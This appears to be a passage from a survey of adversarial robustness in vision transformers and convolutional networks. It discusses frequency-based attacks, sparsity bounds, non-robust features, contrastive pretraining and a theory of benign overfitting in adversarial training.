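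These results also cast doubt on the greater robustness that ViTs show under ordinary attacks. Every change of phase is also a change of pixels, so a perfect pixel attack would always do at least as well as a phase attack at the same image quality. Since the phase attack did better on ViTs, the pixel attack must have missed perturbations that work. Kim, Kim and Lee suggest a reason. When they moved an image steadily in the direction of a pixel perturbation, a transformer's features changed direction sharply, but they did so less under the phase attack. A search that follows gradients will do badly on such a curved path. The search was imperfect on ResNet-50 too, since attacking all frequencies did worse than attacking only the highest, which should never happen with a perfect search.

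Other experiments show that ViTs rely more on coarse structure. *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components* (2022) found that ViT-B performed better than a ResNet on images containing only low frequencies, while Swin used high frequencies better than ViT-B did. Kim, Kim and Lee combined the Fourier magnitudes of one image with the phases of another, which keeps the shapes of the phase image visible. ViT-B predicted the phase image's class in 34% of cases, compared with 2% for ResNet-50.

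The ViT that takes its input from a ResNet is the closest thing to an intervention on the architecture. Under AutoAttack at ε = 0.001, it scored 27.7%, compared with 39.8% for the plain ViT-B/16. After adversarial training, however, a convolutional stem makes ViT-S more robust. Park and Kim, Shao and colleagues, and Kim, Kim and Lee all took their frequency measurements on models without adversarial training. The frequency account therefore describes how such models fail, but it doesn't predict which architecture will benefit most from adversarial training.

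### Sparse attention weights and unseen attacks

Liu and colleagues trained 20 architectures on ℓ∞ perturbations and found large differences in their robustness to ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks. They explain these differences using Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random labels. A class with high complexity can memorise its training data, so its training accuracy is a less reliable guide to its test accuracy.

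They start from a known result for linear classifiers whose weights θ have a p-norm of at most Θ. Adversarial training with limit ε on n examples of d values raises the upper bound on complexity by

ε · Θ · d^(1−1/p) / √n

For CIFAR-10, where d is 3,072, the factor d^(1−1/p) is about 55 when p = 2 and 1 when p = 1. Limiting the ℓ1 norm pushes most weights close to zero, so Liu and colleagues conclude that this sparsity should make adversarial training generalise better. They derive a similar bound for a simplified transformer block.

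One measure of a network's sparsity is the share of its weights that are smaller than 1% of its largest weight. By this measure, PVTv2 and CoAtNet, the two best models against the combined attacks, were the sparsest. Within CoAtNet, the attention weights were sparser than the convolutional ones. On ImageNet, ViT and ResNet were almost equally sparse (0.95 and 0.92), and their accuracies under the combined attacks differed by only about 5 points, compared with 15 on CIFAR-10.

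However, the bound compares training and test error under the same set of perturbations, so it doesn't cover a switch from ℓ∞ to ℓ1. In the linear model, the worst shift in the score is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights under ℓ∞, but to the largest absolute weight under ℓ1. Among weight vectors of the same ℓ2 length, a sparse one has a smaller sum and a larger maximum, so it should do better under ℓ∞ and worse under ℓ1. PVTv2 showed the opposite pattern, doing worse than ResNet under ℓ∞ and far better under ℓ1. Bubeck and Sellke's theorem is also hard to reconcile with the argument. If only s of the p weights are nonzero, s replaces p in their bound apart from a logarithmic factor, which forces a sparse model to be less smooth. The conflict isn't exact, because Liu and colleagues' measure of sparsity counted small weights as well as zeros.

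To test their explanation, Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet with an ℓ1 penalty, which pushes weights towards zero. Its accuracy under the combined attacks rose by about two points, but ResNets trail some transformers by 10 to 20 points. Stronger penalties lowered clean accuracy, and the result depended heavily on the setting. Sparsity may therefore contribute a little, but something else accounts for most of the difference. Changing PVTv2's patch size had a much larger effect.

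### Non-robust features and self-supervised learners

Other explanations concern what a model learns in pretraining. Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that adversarial perturbations exploit non-robust features, which are real patterns in the data that predict the label well but are so faint that a small perturbation can reverse them. Ordinary training rewards the use of any pattern that predicts the label, so the network learns to use these features. Adversarial training makes them useless by reversing them in the training images.

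In the main experiment of "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features", Ilyas et al. perturbed each training image until a network classified it as another class, then labelled it as that class. To a person, nearly every image in the new dataset looks mislabelled. A network trained on this dataset still classified ordinary test images far better than chance, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in real images of the new class. In a second experiment, they built images that kept only the features a robust network uses, and ordinary training on these images produced a model with some robustness.

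Shao and colleagues liken non-robust features to the fine patterns that convolutional networks pick up, and suggest that ViTs use fewer of these features. An attacker would then have to disturb features that other models share, which would explain why perturbations made on ViTs transfer so well. This assumption fits their transfer results, but they did not test it.

If non-robust features are real properties of images, they should be useful beyond supervised learning. Li and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) with contrastive learning, masked-image modelling and diffusion models. Non-robust features worked well for supervised learning but poorly for these self-supervised methods, while natural and robust features worked well for all of them. They concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one kind of training. They also found that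 networks trained normally on the "robust" images had little robustness under AutoAttack, which casts doubt on the second experiment of Ilyas and colleagues.

Self-supervised training can have shortcuts, as supervised training does, so a backbone that learned without labels will not necessarily resist attacks. Results from Çağatan and colleagues suggest that self-supervised training does have them, because the backbones they tested failed under PGD at 1/255 whether or not they had learned from labels. The two sets of experiments on relabelled data are interventions, but neither predicts which pretraining method gives the best starting point for adversarial fine-tuning.

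### Evenly spread representations in contrastive learning

Gupta and colleagues claimed that contrastive learning makes models more fragile than supervised learning. The contrastive loss pushes images apart even when they belong to the same class. In a batch of 4,096 ImageNet pictures, each picture has about four others of its own class. The image vectors end up spread evenly over a sphere. Supervised training gathers each class together and leaves gaps between classes, so a perturbation has to move a vector further to change its label.

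Contrastive models became more robust when researchers detected and removed pairs of similar images that the loss would have pushed apart, but they remained less robust than supervised models. This is good evidence that pushing similar images apart does some harm to robustness.

Pushing individual images apart during pretraining doesn't explain the robustness ranking of released backbones. MoCo v3 and SimCLR share a loss but rank near opposite ends, and DINO and SwAV don't push individual images apart, yet neither beat the supervised model. One possible reason is that SimCLR and MoCo v3 apply the loss after a projection head, which engineers then discard. The vectors may be evenly spread after the head but not in the backbone's output, which the new classification layer uses as input. Comparing how evenly each backbone's own features are spread with its robustness would test this.

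### Benign overfitting in adversarially trained transformers

Adversarial training on a small dataset often leads to robust overfitting. But overfitting can be benign, meaning that a model fits its training data perfectly and still does well on new data. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, worked out when this can happen in a simplified transformer.

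In their model, an image consists of M patches, each a vector of d numbers. One patch contains the signal, a fixed vector μ that depends on the class, and the others contain only random noise. The network has one attention layer and a fixed output layer, and it trains from small random weights. The attacker may move every patch by an ℓ2 distance of up to τ. The signal-to-noise ratio is

SNR = ‖μ‖ / (σ√d)

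where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With N training images, the outcome depends on the size of the attack:

- If τ is at most about ‖μ‖/log h, where h is the width of the attention layer, attention learns to pick out the signal patch. Overfitting is benign if N · SNR² is above a constant.
- If τ is larger but still below about ‖μ‖, the attack cancels what attention would learn. Every patch keeps nearly equal weight and the network behaves like a linear model. Overfitting can still be benign, but it takes a higher N · SNR² and M times as many training steps.
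- If τ is at least ‖μ‖, no classifier can get its robust error below 25%.

In the first two cases, the error on attacked test images is at most exp(−C · d · SNR² · (1 − τ/‖μ‖)²), for some constant C.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues varied the supposed causes directly by training the simplified network on 2 to 22 artificial images at a range of signal-to-noise ratios. As predicted, the boundary between success and failure followed a constant value of N · SNR², where N is the number of training images. They report the same pattern on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet with added noise, and with a full-sized ViT-B.

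The condition on N · SNR² suggests that fine-tuning on a smaller dataset requires a higher signal-to-noise ratio. The flowers dataset in *A Guide to Robust Generalization* has 1,020 training images, about a forty-ninth of CIFAR-10's 50,000, so its ratio would have to be about seven times as high. Pretraining might raise the ratio by making the useful patches stand out, but this is speculation, because the theory assumes training starts from random weights. The theory's other conditions are also unrealistic. They require the patch dimension d to grow at least as fast as N⁴, which is about 10¹² for 1,020 images, while a 16×16 colour patch has 768 values. The main condition is also hard to check in practice, because nobody knows the signal strength of a real photograph.

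The theory doesn't explain why ConvNeXt tends to beat ViT, because earlier work had already found benign overfitting in adversarially trained convolutional networks. The second case resembles the delayed learning that Ngnawé and colleagues saw in fine-tuning at a fixed ε. But ConvNeXt-B, which has no attention to disrupt, showed the same delay, so a failure of attention can't be the whole cause.
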